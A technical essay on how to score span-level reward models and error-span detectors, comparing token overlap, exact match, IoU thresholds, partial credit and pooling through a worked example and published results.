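An evaluator should count each unmatched quote as a wrong prediction and report the share of unmatched quotes separately. Suppose a reward model produces ten quotes, of which six mark the right place, two mark the wrong place and two don't occur in the answer. Precision is 6/10, or 0.60, if the last two count as errors, but 6/8, or 0.75, if the evaluator drops them. Dropping them would favor a model that misquotes difficult passages. For token-based scores, the evaluator can add the tokens of an unmatched quote to the number of predicted tokens and add nothing to the overlap. Recall needs no correction, because the reference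 span counts as missed either way.

Evaluators should also publish any other clean-up they apply to the predicted spans. For example, Goyal and colleagues merge two predicted spans with the same label if fewer than ten characters separate them, which can turn two accurate short spans into one inaccurate long one. If an evaluator uses fuzzy search, publishing scores with and without it would show how much it affects them.

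To estimate how much the format lowers the overall score, the evaluator can have a person place a sample of the repeated and unmatched quotes by hand. With Text2Grad this should often be easy, because the critique usually makes clear which passage the quote refers to. If the score rises a lot after this correction, the reward model was finding the right passages but its quotes didn't identify them properly. If the score barely changes, the problem is in the model's judgement or the reference spans.

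## Computing the overlap scores, with one example scored throughout

Once each predicted span has a position in the answer, an evaluator can compute how much it overlaps with the reference spans. Scoring one short answer with each common formula shows where the results differ and why.

### The example

A user asks how to get red wine out of a wool sweater, and a language model replies:

> To start, blot the stain with a clean, dry cloth. Then add salt and scrub it hard with boiling water for about ten minutes. If any red remains, just pour on undiluted bleach. Wash it once or twice before drying.

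The answer has 40 words. To keep the arithmetic simple, each word, with any attached punctuation, counts as one token, and tokens are numbered from 1. An annotator and a reward model have each marked one good span and two poor ones.

| Polarity | Reference span | Predicted span |
|---|---|---|
| good | 3–10, "blot the stain with a clean, dry cloth" | 3–10, the same words |
| poor | 15–20, "scrub it hard with boiling water" | 17–24, "hard with boiling water for about ten minutes" |
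| poor | 30–33, "pour on undiluted bleach" | 36–38, "once or twice" |

Scrubbing and boiling water shrink wool, and bleach destroys it, so the annotator had good reason to mark both passages as poor. The reward model marked the scrubbing passage, but its span starts two words late and ends four words late. It missed the bleach passage and marked "once or twice" instead, perhaps because the phrase is vague. It marked the good span exactly, so the calculations below are for the poor spans unless stated otherwise.

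### Scores on covered text

The simplest scores compare which tokens the two sides cover. If $A$ is the set of tokens that the reference marks as poor, and $\hat{A}$ is the set that the reward model marks as poor, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{A} \cap A|}{|\hat{A}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat{A} \cap A|}{|A|}.$$

The reward model marks 8 + 3 = 11 tokens and the reference marks 6 + 4 = 10. Both mark tokens 17 to 20, so token precision is 4/11, or 0.36, and token recall is 4/10, or 0.40.

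Two formulas combine these into a single number. One is F1, and the other is intersection over union (IoU), the shared text divided by all the text that either side covers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|\hat{A} \cap A|}{|\hat{A}| + |A|} = \frac{8}{21} \approx 0.38, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{A} \cap A|}{|\hat{A} \cup A|} = \frac{4}{17} \approx 0.24.$$

For a single set of marks, IoU equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so either score can be computed from the other. But IoU is lower than F1 when the marks overlap only partly, so a reader who compares one project's F1 with another's IoU may wrongly conclude that the second reward model is worse.

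Researchers who study translation errors often use scores like these. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) defines precision over the positions of all the words in the marked spans, and *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) does the same with characters.

These scores ignore how the marked text divides into spans. If the reward model had listed its 11 tokens as 11 one-word spans, its scores would be the same. This suits a token reward, which depends only on the polarity of the mark on each token. It suits fault counting less well, because long spans count for more than short ones. A reward model that marked only the scrubbing, with perfect boundaries, would have a recall of 6/10, while one that marked only the bleach would have a recall of 4/10, although the bleach is probably the worse advice.

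### Scores on paired spans

To count faults instead, the evaluator pairs predicted spans with reference spans of the same polarity and decides which pairs match. Precision is $|M|/|\hat{S}|$ and recall is $|M|/|S|$, where $\hat{S}$ is the set of predicted spans, $S$ is the set of reference spans and $M$ is the set of matching pairs. The evaluator must also define what counts as a match.

*Exact match* counts a predicted span only if its start and end both match those of an annotated span. Neither predicted span meets this requirement, so the reward model scores 0 of 2, the same as if it had marked two random phrases.

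Under *any overlap*, two spans match if they share at least one token. The two spans about scrubbing match and the other two don't, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2. The score would be the same if the reward model had marked the words about scrubbing perfectly or had marked only the word "scrub".

A *threshold* sets the required overlap somewhere in between. The two spans about scrubbing share 4 tokens and together cover tokens 15 to 24, so their IoU is 4/10. They match if the threshold is 0.2 but not if it is 0.5. Thresholds vary between projects. *PVminerLLM* (2026), which extracts passages from patients' messages, uses a token overlap (Jaccard, another name for IoU) of 0.6. *DAMASHA* (2025), on finding the AI-written parts of a text, reports results at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so readers can see how fast the score falls as the threshold rises.

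Even "50% overlap" has several meanings, because researchers divide the shared text by different things.

| What the shared text is compared with | Value for the scrubbing pair | Passes at 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| all the text either span covers (IoU) | 4/10 = 0.40 | no |
| each span separately, and both must pass | 4/6 = 0.67 and 4/8 = 0.50 | yes, just |
| the shorter span | 4/6 = 0.67 | yes |

*HiMATE* (2025), a system for evaluating translations, requires the shared text to make up a set proportion of both spans. *REDACT* (2026), a test of software that finds personal information, compares the shared text with only the shorter span in its "fuzzy matching". This is the most lenient of the three methods, since a one-word prediction inside a long reference span scores 1.0. In a real example from *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), spans of 60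 and 40 characters share 34 characters. The overlap is 0.85 of the shorter span, but the IoU is only 0.52.

### Partial credit

A threshold turns a small difference into a whole match or none. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, propose giving each pair credit in proportion to its overlap. They pair each predicted span with at most one reference span, allow any pair that shares at least one character, and compute

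$$P = \frac{1}{|\hat{S}|}\sum_{(\hat{s},s)\in M}\frac{|\hat{s}\cap s|}{|\hat{s}|}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(\hat{s},s)\in M}\frac{|\hat{s}\cap s|}{|s|}.$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is a predicted span and $s$ is the reference span paired with it. If several pairings are possible, the calculation uses the one with the highest F1.

In the example, the predicted scrubbing span has 8 tokens, the reference span has 6, and they share 4. The other predicted span and the other reference span have no match, so each contributes 0. Precision is (4/8 + 0)/2 = 0.25, recall is (4/6 + 0)/2 = 0.33, and F1 is 0.29. Each span has the same weight whatever its length, so finding only the bleach span would now give the same recall as finding only the scrubbing span.

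### Predictions inside the reference

Annotators often mark a whole clause when only a few words in it are wrong. On that view, a reference span is a region that contains the fault, and a narrower prediction inside the region is just as good. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, turn this into a formula called Span Coverage F1:

$$P_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{predicted spans that lie inside a reference span}}{\text{all predicted spans}},$$

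$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{reference spans that contain a predicted span}}{\text{all reference spans}}.$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares. In the example it is 0, because the prediction about scrubbing runs four words past the end of the reference span. If the reward model had marked only tokens 17 to 20, ending at "water", both shares would be 1/2 and the score would be 0.5.

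The way people annotate gives some support to the idea. Belikova and Rykov looked at 6,280 pairs of annotations in which two people had marked false statements in the same text differently. In 22% of the pairs, one person's spans lay inside the other's and both people had marked the same number of spans.

But the formula gives no credit to a prediction that is even one word too wide, and full credit to one that is too narrow. A reward model that marked only "boiling" and "bleach" would score 1.0, and in training the other eight poor tokens would receive no penalty. Belikova and Rykov present the score as a complement to measures of overlap, and for a reward model it should not be used alone.

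The next table gives F1 for the poor spans under each rule. The last column shows F1 if the reward model drops the four extra words "for about ten minutes".

| Rule | First prediction 17–24 | First prediction 17–20 |
|---|---|---|
| covered tokens | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| exact match | 0 | 0 |
| any overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pair IoU of at least 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pair IoU of at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
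| partial credit | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The narrower span is a clear improvement because it removes a penalty from four tokens the annotator left unmarked. The scores for exact match, any overlap and the low threshold don't change. The scores for the 0.5 threshold and Span Coverage F1 both rise from 0 to 0.50, which overstates the improvement. Those for covered tokens and partial credit rise by about a tenth.

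### Pairing, units and polarity

Several decisions in the scoring program can change the result even when the reward model's marks stay the same.

Precision can depend on whether several predictions may share a reference span. If the reward model splits its span about scrubbing into "hard with" and "boiling water for about ten minutes", it marks the same tokens but now has three predicted poor spans. Under *free pairing*, which lets predictions share a reference span, two of the three match, and precision rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when any overlap counts as a match. Under one-to-one pairing, only one can match, and precision falls to 1/3. Free pairing can also make the number of matched predictions differ from the number of matched reference spans. *In the Blind* (2026) reports an automatic system that matched 859 of 1,874 human error spans, while 878 of its own 4,433 spans matched a human one,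 because several predictions can fall inside one human span.

Free pairing has a more serious weakness with long spans. A single prediction that runs from "scrub" to "bleach" overlaps both reference spans. If any overlap counts as a match, free pairing gives this prediction perfect precision and recall, while one-to-one pairing limits recall to 1/2. The two pairing rules give the same scores if a match requires an IoU above 0.5 and no two predicted spans or two reference spans overlap. Each match then covers more than half of both spans, which leaves too little text for either to match another span.

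One-to-one pairing harshly penalizes a reward model for sensibly splitting a long fault in two. Belikova and Rykov test a compromise borrowed from software that finds text in images. Several predictions can jointly match a reference span if together they cover at least 80% of it and at least 40% of each prediction lies inside it. Each span in such a group gets a credit of 0.8 instead of 1.

**Characters or tokens.** In the example, the predicted poor spans contain 59 characters, counting spaces and full stops. The reference spans contain 57, and the two sets share 23, so F1 is 0.40 instead of 0.38. The difference is small here, but missing "undiluted" counts as nine missed characters and missing "on" counts as two. Perrella and colleagues chose characters because the score then doesn't depend on a tokenizer, and because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. They expect the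 extra weight on long words to be negligible but didn't test this. For a reward model, the policy's tokens are the better unit because they receive the rewards. Characters are useful for comparing results across policies with different tokenizers.

**Scoring good and poor spans together or separately.** In the example, the reward model has an F1 of 1 on the good span and 0.38 on the poor ones. If the evaluator combines them, the prediction and the reference share 12 tokens, out of 19 predicted and 18 in the reference, and F1 is 0.65. The combined score doesn't show that the reward model missed the advice to use bleach. It also gives more weight to whichever polarity has more marked text.

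Ignoring polarity altogether is worse. If the reward model had labelled "blot the stain with a clean, dry cloth" as poor, a score that compares only marked and unmarked text would still be 0.65. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* also reports a version of its score that gives half credit when a prediction overlaps an error of a different severity. That is reasonable for confusing minor errors with major ones, but confusing good with poor should earn no credit because it reverses the reward.

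### Answers with nothing to mark

Many answers have no poor spans, and the formulas above then divide by zero. Perrella and colleagues set precision to 1 if the model marks nothing and recall to 1 if the reference marks nothing. F1 is therefore 1 if neither marks anything and 0 if only one does.

This convention treats small and large false alarms the same. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, describe the problem for the character F1 used in a translation contest. When the reference is empty, nothing can overlap with it, so a prediction that marks one character gets 0, and so does one that marks the whole text. This matters for their method, which has a model write many candidate annotations of the same translation and then picks the one most similar to the others on average. When one of the others is empty, the character F1 gives every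 non-empty candidate 0 in that comparison, which doesn't help to rank them.

Their alternative, SoftF1, compares the two sets of marks across the whole text. In a simplified version without severities, $d$ is the number of positions that only one side marks and $L$ is the length of the text:

$$\text{SoftP} = 1 - \frac{d}{L + |\hat{A}|}, \qquad \text{SoftR} = 1 - \frac{d}{L + |A|}.$$

SoftF1 is their harmonic mean. For a flawless 40-token answer with no reference spans, one wrongly marked token gives a SoftF1 of 0.98 and 20 give 0.57, so the score now separates the small mistake from the large one.

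SoftF1 also has a weakness, because a reward model can score well by marking nothing when most of the text is neutral. In the wool answer, the reward model's poor spans differ from the reference on 13 tokens, for a SoftF1 of 0.74. If it had marked nothing as poor, it would have differed on only 10 tokens and scored 0.77. SoftF1 is therefore a poor choice for judging whether a reward model finds faults.

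A simpler remedy is to add up the counts over all answers before computing F1. Suppose the dataset has only the wool answer and one flawless answer. If the reward model marks one token of the flawless answer as poor, the totals are 12 predicted tokens, 10 reference tokens and 4 shared, and F1 is 0.36. If it marks 20 tokens, the totals are 31, 10 and 4, and F1 falls to 0.20. Averaging the two answers' separate F1 scores would give 0.19 in both cases.

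### Pooling or averaging

Adding up the counts across answers before computing a score is called *pooling*, or micro-averaging. The alternative, macro-averaging, computes a score for each answer and then takes the mean. Pooling gives more weight to answers with many spans, while macro-averaging weights every answer equally.

Answers with no poor spans distort macro-averaged scores. If half of the answers have none, a reward model that never marks anything as poor gets 1 on those answers and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.5, even though its pooled recall and pooled F1 are both 0. In one of the translation datasets that Perrella and colleagues used, 77% of the texts had no marked errors, so a system that marked no errors would average 0.77.

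The researchers tested this, and the matching rules, on errors that four language models had marked in translations from contests held between 2022 and 2024. They made the marks worse in a known way and checked whether each score fell, as it should.

In one test, researchers extended every predicted span by more and more characters on both sides. The exact-match score dropped almost to zero after a small extension, and the partial-credit score fell as the spans grew. The any-overlap score rose, because longer spans are more likely to touch an error. In the other test, they deleted predicted spans at random. The pooled scores fell, but the macro-averaged scores rose because more texts ended up with no predicted spans. When they deleted spans only from texts where a model had marked a single error, the macro-averaged scores rose even further.

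Perrella and colleagues therefore recommend partial credit with one-to-one pairing, with scores pooled over the whole dataset. For partial credit, pooling means averaging precision over every predicted span in the dataset and recall over every reference span.

Their recommendation is sound, but widening a span can still raise the partial-credit score in a single case. If the reward model extended both of its poor spans in the wool answer by three words on each side, as far as the text allows, the spans would cover all of the scrubbing and the word "bleach". The any-overlap score would rise from 0.50 to 1, and the partial-credit score from 0.29 to 0.38. Marking the entire answer as one poor span would lower the partial-credit score to 0.23, while the any-overlap score would still be 0.67.

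Developers respond to such incentives. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (Alamr, Altuwaijri and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a contest in which half of the score for finding translation errors depended on character overlap. GPT-5.5 tended to mark only the word it judged wrong, so the team used a small model trained on the contest's annotations to widen its spans. The overall score rose from 0.469 to 0.479. The wider spans may well have been closer to what the annotators usually marked, but widening them did not require finding any more errors.

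Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, accept the argument for pooling but keep any overlap as their main rule and use partial credit as a check. They do this because they mainly want to know whether an evaluator has located an error, and partial credit also depends on where annotators draw the boundaries. They score a held-out professional annotator in the same way as the automatic systems, which gives a human reference point of 0.46 for their lenient scores.

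If a person will read the marked text and correct it, any overlap is probably enough. The case for partial credit is stronger for a reward model, because a program turns its span boundaries directly into rewards without such a reader.

Part of the argument for partial credit doesn't apply to reward models, though. Perrella and colleagues object to scores on covered text because translation annotators give each error a severity regardless of its length, so a long error shouldn't count for more than a short one. In Text2Grad, every marked token gets +1 or −1, so the six-word span about scrubbing carries more total reward than the four-word span about bleach. An evaluator needs both a score on covered tokens, which reflects the rewards the policy receives, and a score on paired spans, which reflects how many faults the reward model found.

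### A minimum report

No single number can replace the details above. A boundary score with no formula is harder still to interpret. Text2Grad's boundary scores of 0.40 and 0.27 are values of a measure called the Overlap Unit Index, for which the paper prints no formula. A useful report needs little more than the following:

- the number of answers, the number with no reference spans of each polarity, and the number and average length of the reference and predicted spans
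- pooled token precision and token recall for good and poor spans separately, counted in the policy's tokens
- the number of exact matches and the mean IoU of the paired spans, again for each polarity, with the pairing rule
- a table that compares the reference label of every token with the predicted label
- the same scores for at least one simple baseline.

For the wool answer, with one-to-one pairing, the figures for each polarity are as follows.

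| | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Reference spans | 1 | 2 |
| Predicted spans | 1 | 2 |
| Token precision | 8/8 | 4/11 |
| Token recall | 8/8 | 4/10 |
| Exact matches | 1 | 0 |
| Pairs that overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Mean IoU of those pairs | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The mean IoU should appear with the number of pairs, because it leaves out the two poor spans that have no partner. The mean would be 0.20 if the evaluator counted the missed reference span as 0.

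The table of token labels shows what kind of mistakes the reward model makes.

| Reference label | Predicted good | Predicted neutral | Predicted poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| good (8 tokens) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| neutral (22 tokens) | 0 | 15 | 7 |
| poor (10 tokens) | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Each cell corresponds to either a correct token reward or a mistaken one. Six tokens that should have had −1 get 0, and seven that should have had 0 get −1. No token gets the opposite of its correct reward, which precision and recall don't show.

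The table also gives token accuracy, the share of tokens with the right label, which is 27 out of 40 here. Accuracy is a poor headline figure because it mostly reflects how the neutral text was labelled. In *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, Nakada, Saito and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could mark the false words in descriptions of videos. One model labelled 78.5% of the tokens correctly but found only 1.6% of the false ones. The paper otherwise reports its results well, giving token precision and recall alongside the share of spans found under both exact match and any overlap.

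A random baseline shows how much of a score could come from chance. Eleven tokens picked at random from the wool answer would include 2.75 of the ten poor ones on average, for an expected F1 of 0.26, so the reward model's 0.38 is only a little better than chance. On a real dataset, the evaluator can move each predicted span to a random place in the same answer. This preserves the span lengths and also gives a baseline for the paired scores.

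A tougher baseline widens each predicted span to the full sentence around it, which keeps the reward model's choice of sentences but discards its boundaries. In the wool answer, the predicted poor spans become the second and last sentences, which together have 21 tokens and cover six of the ten poor tokens. Token precision falls to 0.29, token recall rises to 0.60, and F1 is 0.39, slightly higher than with the original boundaries. The IoU of the scrubbing pair also rises, from 0.40 to 0.43. On this answer, the reward model's poor boundaries are no better than those of a sentence splitter. If the same were true across a whole dataset, a developer could reward whole sentences, as Wu and colleagues did, without lowering these scores.

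## How much the choice of score changes the result

The same two poor spans in the wool answer scored anywhere from 0 to 0.50, depending on the formula. Several projects have scored larger sets of real spans in more than one way and found gaps at least as wide. None of them tested a reward model or had to tell good spans from poor ones, but they faced the same difficulty with boundaries. Most looked for errors in a text, one for machine-written passages, and one for evidence that answers a question.

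### The same marks against two references

Belikova and Rykov, who proposed Span Coverage F1, compared it with five other scores on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of language-model answers in which people marked the false passages. The English part has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks, an average of nearly eleven annotators per answer.

The researchers used a leave-one-annotator-out design. They treated one annotator's marks as a prediction and built two references from everyone else's. The *majority* reference contains the characters that more than half of the remaining annotators marked, and the *union* contains every character that at least one of them marked.

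Suppose five people check the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in May 1899", where the year should be 1889. Three of them mark "1899", one marks "May 1899" and one marks "opened in May 1899". If we hold out one of the three who marked only the year, the majority reference from the other four is "1899", which matches the held-out mark exactly. The union reference is "opened in May 1899", so the mark is no longer an exact match and its character F1 drops from 1 to 0.36, but its Span Coverage F1 is 1 against both references. If we instead hold out the person who marked "May 1899", Span Coverage F1 is 0 against the majority reference, because "May" is outside it, and 1 against the union.

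The next table gives averages over the whole dataset. DetEval-1D, the compromise described earlier, requires predictions to cover at least 80% of a reference span. CLEval-1D counts covered characters and subtracts one for each extra piece when a span is split or merged.

| Score | Majority reference | Union reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
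| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The annotators' marks are the same in both columns. Exact span F1 still fell by three quarters, because few people mark the full stretch covered by the combined marks of ten others. Span Coverage F1 nearly doubled, because a prediction is more likely to fit inside a wider reference. The scores based on covered characters changed least.

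These are averages over texts, but Belikova and Rykov found the same pattern when they pooled the counts. Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.369 to 0.713, DetEval-1D fell from 0.534 to 0.198, and character IoU hardly changed, from 0.455 to 0.461.

The human character F1 of 0.653 would be a misleading ceiling for a reward model scored against one annotator, because a majority of ten people smooths out individual habits and is probably easier to agree with than any one of them.

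Belikova and Rykov then looked at particular kinds of disagreement. In 376 cases, the held-out marks lay strictly inside the union and had the same number of separate spans. In others, the marks only partly overlapped the union. The researchers also tested an artificial prediction that marked a single character inside each reference span.

| Score | Inside the union | Partly overlapping | One character per span |
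|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.605 | 0.664 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.503 | 0.551 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1.000 | 0.347 | 1.000 |

The choice between character F1 and Span Coverage F1 even changes which group of annotators scores better. Annotators whose marks partly overlapped the union scored slightly higher on character F1 than those whose marks lay inside it, but much lower on Span Coverage F1.

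The one-character test is an extreme case of Span Coverage F1's leniency towards narrow predictions. The predictions contained only 3.1% of the reference text on average but still received a perfect score.

### Covered text and separate spans

Many of the differences come from whether a score is computed over all the marked text together or over each span separately. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *ACL-Verbatim*. They built a system that answers questions about research papers by quoting passages from them, and needed to compare its quotes with the passages people had marked as relevant.

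Suppose a text of 100 characters has two relevant spans of 45 characters each, with a gap of 10 characters between them, and a system marks the whole text as one span. Its only mistake is including the gap, but exact match counts it as finding neither span. Recski and colleagues therefore prefer to score the covered words, for which they give a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1.0. The other formulas from the wool example give a wide range of results for this case.

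| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| covered text | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any overlap, free pairing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| any overlap, one-to-one pairing | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| partial credit, one-to-one pairing | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This example is a convincing argument against exact match, since nobody reading the quote would mind ten extra characters. It is a weaker argument for scoring covered text alone. If the two spans were separate errors, the system would have reported one error instead of two and still scored an F1 of 0.95.

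*DAMASHA* reports a larger gap on real data. Its models label each token as human or machine-written in texts that people and language models wrote together. The best model has a token F1 of 0.98 but a "strict" span score of only 0.45. The researchers explain that a boundary shift of one or two tokens makes a whole span count as wrong. They also report a relaxed accuracy of 0.82, which counts a span as a match if its IoU is at least 0.5.

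The paper's main results don't fit this explanation. The same model matched 45.7% of machine-written passages at an IoU threshold of 0.3, 44.4% at 0.5, 42.1% at 0.7 and 37.2% at 0.9. So the "strict" score of 0.45 already allows large boundary errors. If a prediction for a 20-token passage starts and ends two tokens late, its IoU is 18/22, or 0.82, which passes at 0.7. The relaxed accuracy of 0.82 is weak evidence because it conflicts with the 44.4% reported at the same threshold of 0.5, and the paper gives no formula for it.

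The threshold results suggest that when the model found a passage, it usually placed the boundaries well, since about four fifths of the passages it matched at 0.3 still matched at 0.9. But more than half of the passages had no match even at 0.3. The token score on the same texts was 0.98, so the unmatched passages must contain very little text, or the model must have split or joined longer passages by getting a few tokens wrong.

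A token score can hide severe splitting. A weaker model in the same paper had a token F1 of 0.82 and matched 32% of the machine-written passages at an IoU of 0.3. But only 0.5% of its predicted spans matched a real passage, which implies that it predicted roughly 60 spans for every real passage.

### How much overlap means the same problem

Evaluators who compare separate spans usually choose the IoU threshold by personal judgment. *JuICE* (2026) describes a way to choose it from data. The dataset covers stories, creative ideas and practical advice that language models wrote for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers and two language models marked cultural and linguistic errors, such as a coffee shop in a story set in Bangladesh, where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. A span stayed in the dataset only if all the people who checked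 it agreed that it was an error, which left 7,470 spans in 1,050 responses.

The researchers wanted to use these spans to test language models as judges, so they needed a threshold for deciding when a judge's span and a reference span referred to the same error.

1. They paired spans from the judges with spans from the dataset, along with the written reason for each.
2. They had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, decide for each pair whether both spans pointed to the same underlying problem.
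3. They made the same decision from the IoU alone, counting the pair as the same if the share of common words exceeded a threshold $t$.
4. They tried different values of $t$ and, for each judge, kept the one that agreed best with Gemma's decisions.

The median best threshold was 0.2. At that threshold, decisions based on IoU agreed with Gemma's with an average F1 of 0.79.

A threshold of 0.2 is very lenient. If a reference span is "coffee shop" and a judge marks the whole nine-word sentence around it, the IoU is 2/9, or 0.22, which counts as a match. At the more usual threshold of 0.5, the judge would get no credit for a fault it had identified. The result supports the suspicion that much boundary disagreement is between people or models that have identified the same thing but marked different amounts of text.

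The method has two weaknesses. With an F1 of 0.79, the words and the reasons still disagree on many pairs, so no threshold separates them cleanly. The standard is also the opinion of another model, Gemma, which was one of the judges under test. An evaluator could repeat the procedure with human readers on a few hundred pairs, which would take fairly little work because people would only need to compare two reasons. The Text2Grad reward model would suit this well because it writes a critique along with its spans.

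Even with the lenient threshold, the judges did poorly. The best was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a precision of 0.46, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.51. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.50 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.44. These were leading models in spring 2026, and later ones may do better. The judges were weakest on omissions, where a response lacked cultural context it needed, and the six best judges found only 19–31% of these errors. Missing content has no natural position in a text, so the judges may have failed partly because they had to mark a span.

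### When the ranking changes

A developer who only wants to choose the better of two models may not care about the absolute score, as long as every reasonable scoring method puts the same model ahead. Changing the threshold seems fairly unlikely to alter the ranking much. As *JuICE* raised the IoU threshold, all the judges' scores fell, but most judges kept their rank.

Changing the kind of score is riskier. Recski and colleagues tested their extractors on 100 pairs, each made up of a query and a passage from a research paper, and reported word F1 and two other scores. *Containment* is the share of predicted spans that lie wholly inside a reference span. *Coverage* is the share of reference spans that the predictions cover completely. The results below are percentages.

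| Extractor | Word F1 | Containment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small model trained for the task | 53.6 | 27.3 | 35.9 |
| GLM-5, a large language model | 48.7 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| Nemotron-120B, with a prompt that asks for wider passages | 40.7 | 29.9 | 59.0 |

In each column, a different extractor scores best among all those tested. GLM-5 tends to quote narrowly and Nemotron broadly, while ModernBERT does well on word F1 partly because it marks nothing when the passage is irrelevant. The reference had no spans in 53 of the 100 pairs. ModernBERT left 60 empty, whereas one of the broadly quoting language models left only 35. The dataset is small and the researchers annotated it themselves, so the exact figures matter less than how the ranking changes from one score to another.

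The choice of reference can also change the ranking. Two language models had helped to find the errors in *JuICE*, so the researchers also scored the judges against only the errors that people had found. The highest F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.26, and Gemma 4 31B replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the top-scoring judge. Gemini's recall fell only from 0.55 to 0.46, but its F1 halved to 0.25, which implies that its precision fell from 0.46 to about 0.17. Such a drop is expected when the reference is incomplete. People had found about 2.3 errors per response, compared with 7.1 in the full dataset, and judges lost precision for finding the remaining errors, even though native speakers had confirmed them.

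### Improvements that depend on the score

The same problem arises when a developer wants to know whether a change improved a system. For a contest on finding errors in Arabic translations, Alamr and colleagues used a small model to widen the spans that GPT-5.5 had marked. They also checked each change with partial credit and pooled counts, the method that Perrella and colleagues recommend. The table shows how much each change added to the two scores. Cross-validation used 1,263 translations, and the development set had 138.

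| Change | Data | Contest score | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening spans | cross-validation | +0.0090 | +0.0019 |
| Widening spans | development set | +0.0059 | −0.0014 |
| Joining neighbouring fragments | cross-validation | +0.0069 | +0.0095 |
| Adding spans that a further model supported | development set | +0.0163 | +0.0199 |

In cross-validation, widening looks like the better of the two changes by the contest score, but much the worse by partial credit. On the development set, it raises one score and lowers the other. Wider spans cover more of the reference text, which helps the character-overlap part of the contest score. Under partial credit, the extra text also lowers the precision of each pair. In one translation, GPT-5.5 had marked exactly the right word, and widening added six characters from the next word, which cut the character F1 from 1.0 to 0.571.

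Adding new spans helped under both scores. An improvement that appears under both is more likely to be real, but all of these gains are small, and the development set is too small to show much on its own.

The researchers also tried a baseline that used no model and marked each whole translation as a single error of the most common category. Its main score on the development set was 0.3687, compared with 0.2612 for the organizers' own baseline model, but its exact-match F1 was only 0.0474. A contest entry that reported only the main score could therefore have seemed reasonably good without locating any errors.

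### Missed errors

The largest problem for the systems in these experiments was finding the errors, which no choice of formula would have fixed. Alamr and colleagues broke down the mistakes of GPT-5.5 with widened spans in cross-validation, counting two spans as a match if they shared any character. Of the 2,240 spans the annotators marked, 772 (34%) had no match, and neither did 1,773 (55%) of the 3,241 spans the system predicted. The system chose the wrong error category in 368 (25%) of the 1,468 matched pairs.

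Strict boundary matching doesn't explain these figures, since an overlap of a single character counted as a match. Some of the unmatched predictions may be real errors that the annotators left out, but that wouldn't explain the 772 misses.

The sentence test in *JuICE* also suggests that choosing boundaries was not the judges' main difficulty. The researchers showed the judges one sentence at a time, with the full response as context, and asked only whether it contained an error. Although the judges no longer had to choose a boundary, the best F1 rose only from 0.51 to 0.57, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 0.44 to 0.37. The comparison is rough because the tasks also differ in other ways.

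An evaluator who sees a low boundary score should first check how many reference spans have no overlapping prediction, because misplaced boundaries can only explain errors on the remaining spans. In DAMASHA and the Arabic contest, too many spans lacked an adequate match for small boundary shifts to be the main explanation.

### Choosing a score for the purpose

**Highlighting for a reader.** Readers can usually see what is wrong with an answer once the highlight is in the right area, so a score with a low IoU threshold is a sensible main score. Preferably, the threshold has been checked against readers' judgments of whether two spans refer to the same problem. The report should also include the share of the text that the system highlights, because a system that marks everything saves the reader no work. Span Coverage F1 can be useful if the annotators marked whole clauses and a narrower highlight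 would serve just as well, but it should be reported with character recall to catch highlights that are too short to understand.

To count errors, the evaluator should pair spans one to one, accept a small overlap as a match, and pool the counts over the dataset. One-to-one pairing matters more than the exact overlap threshold, because otherwise one long span could match several errors. The evaluator should also report precision and recall separately, because the total number of predicted errors can match the annotators' total by accident. If the Arabic system had made 772 false predictions instead of 1,773, it would have reported 2,240 errors, exactly as many as the annotators, while still missing a third of theirs.

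When the spans are used to give token rewards, the main score should be precision and recall on covered tokens, separately for good and poor text, because each wrongly labelled token receives a wrong reward. In the example with the merged spans, this score shows that most of the text has the right label and only the gap has the wrong one, whereas exact match would treat the prediction as a complete failure. Span Coverage F1 is too lenient to be the main score, because it can be perfect when almost all of the marked text has lost its reward.

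Token scores need a second score beside them. A wrong date may be the worst fault in an answer but take up only two or three tokens, so a reward model could miss every wrong date and its token score would barely drop. The share of reference spans with a one-to-one match would reveal these misses. Partial credit is a useful further check on any change that makes spans longer, and the scores for marking the whole answer show how high a reward model could score without locating anything.

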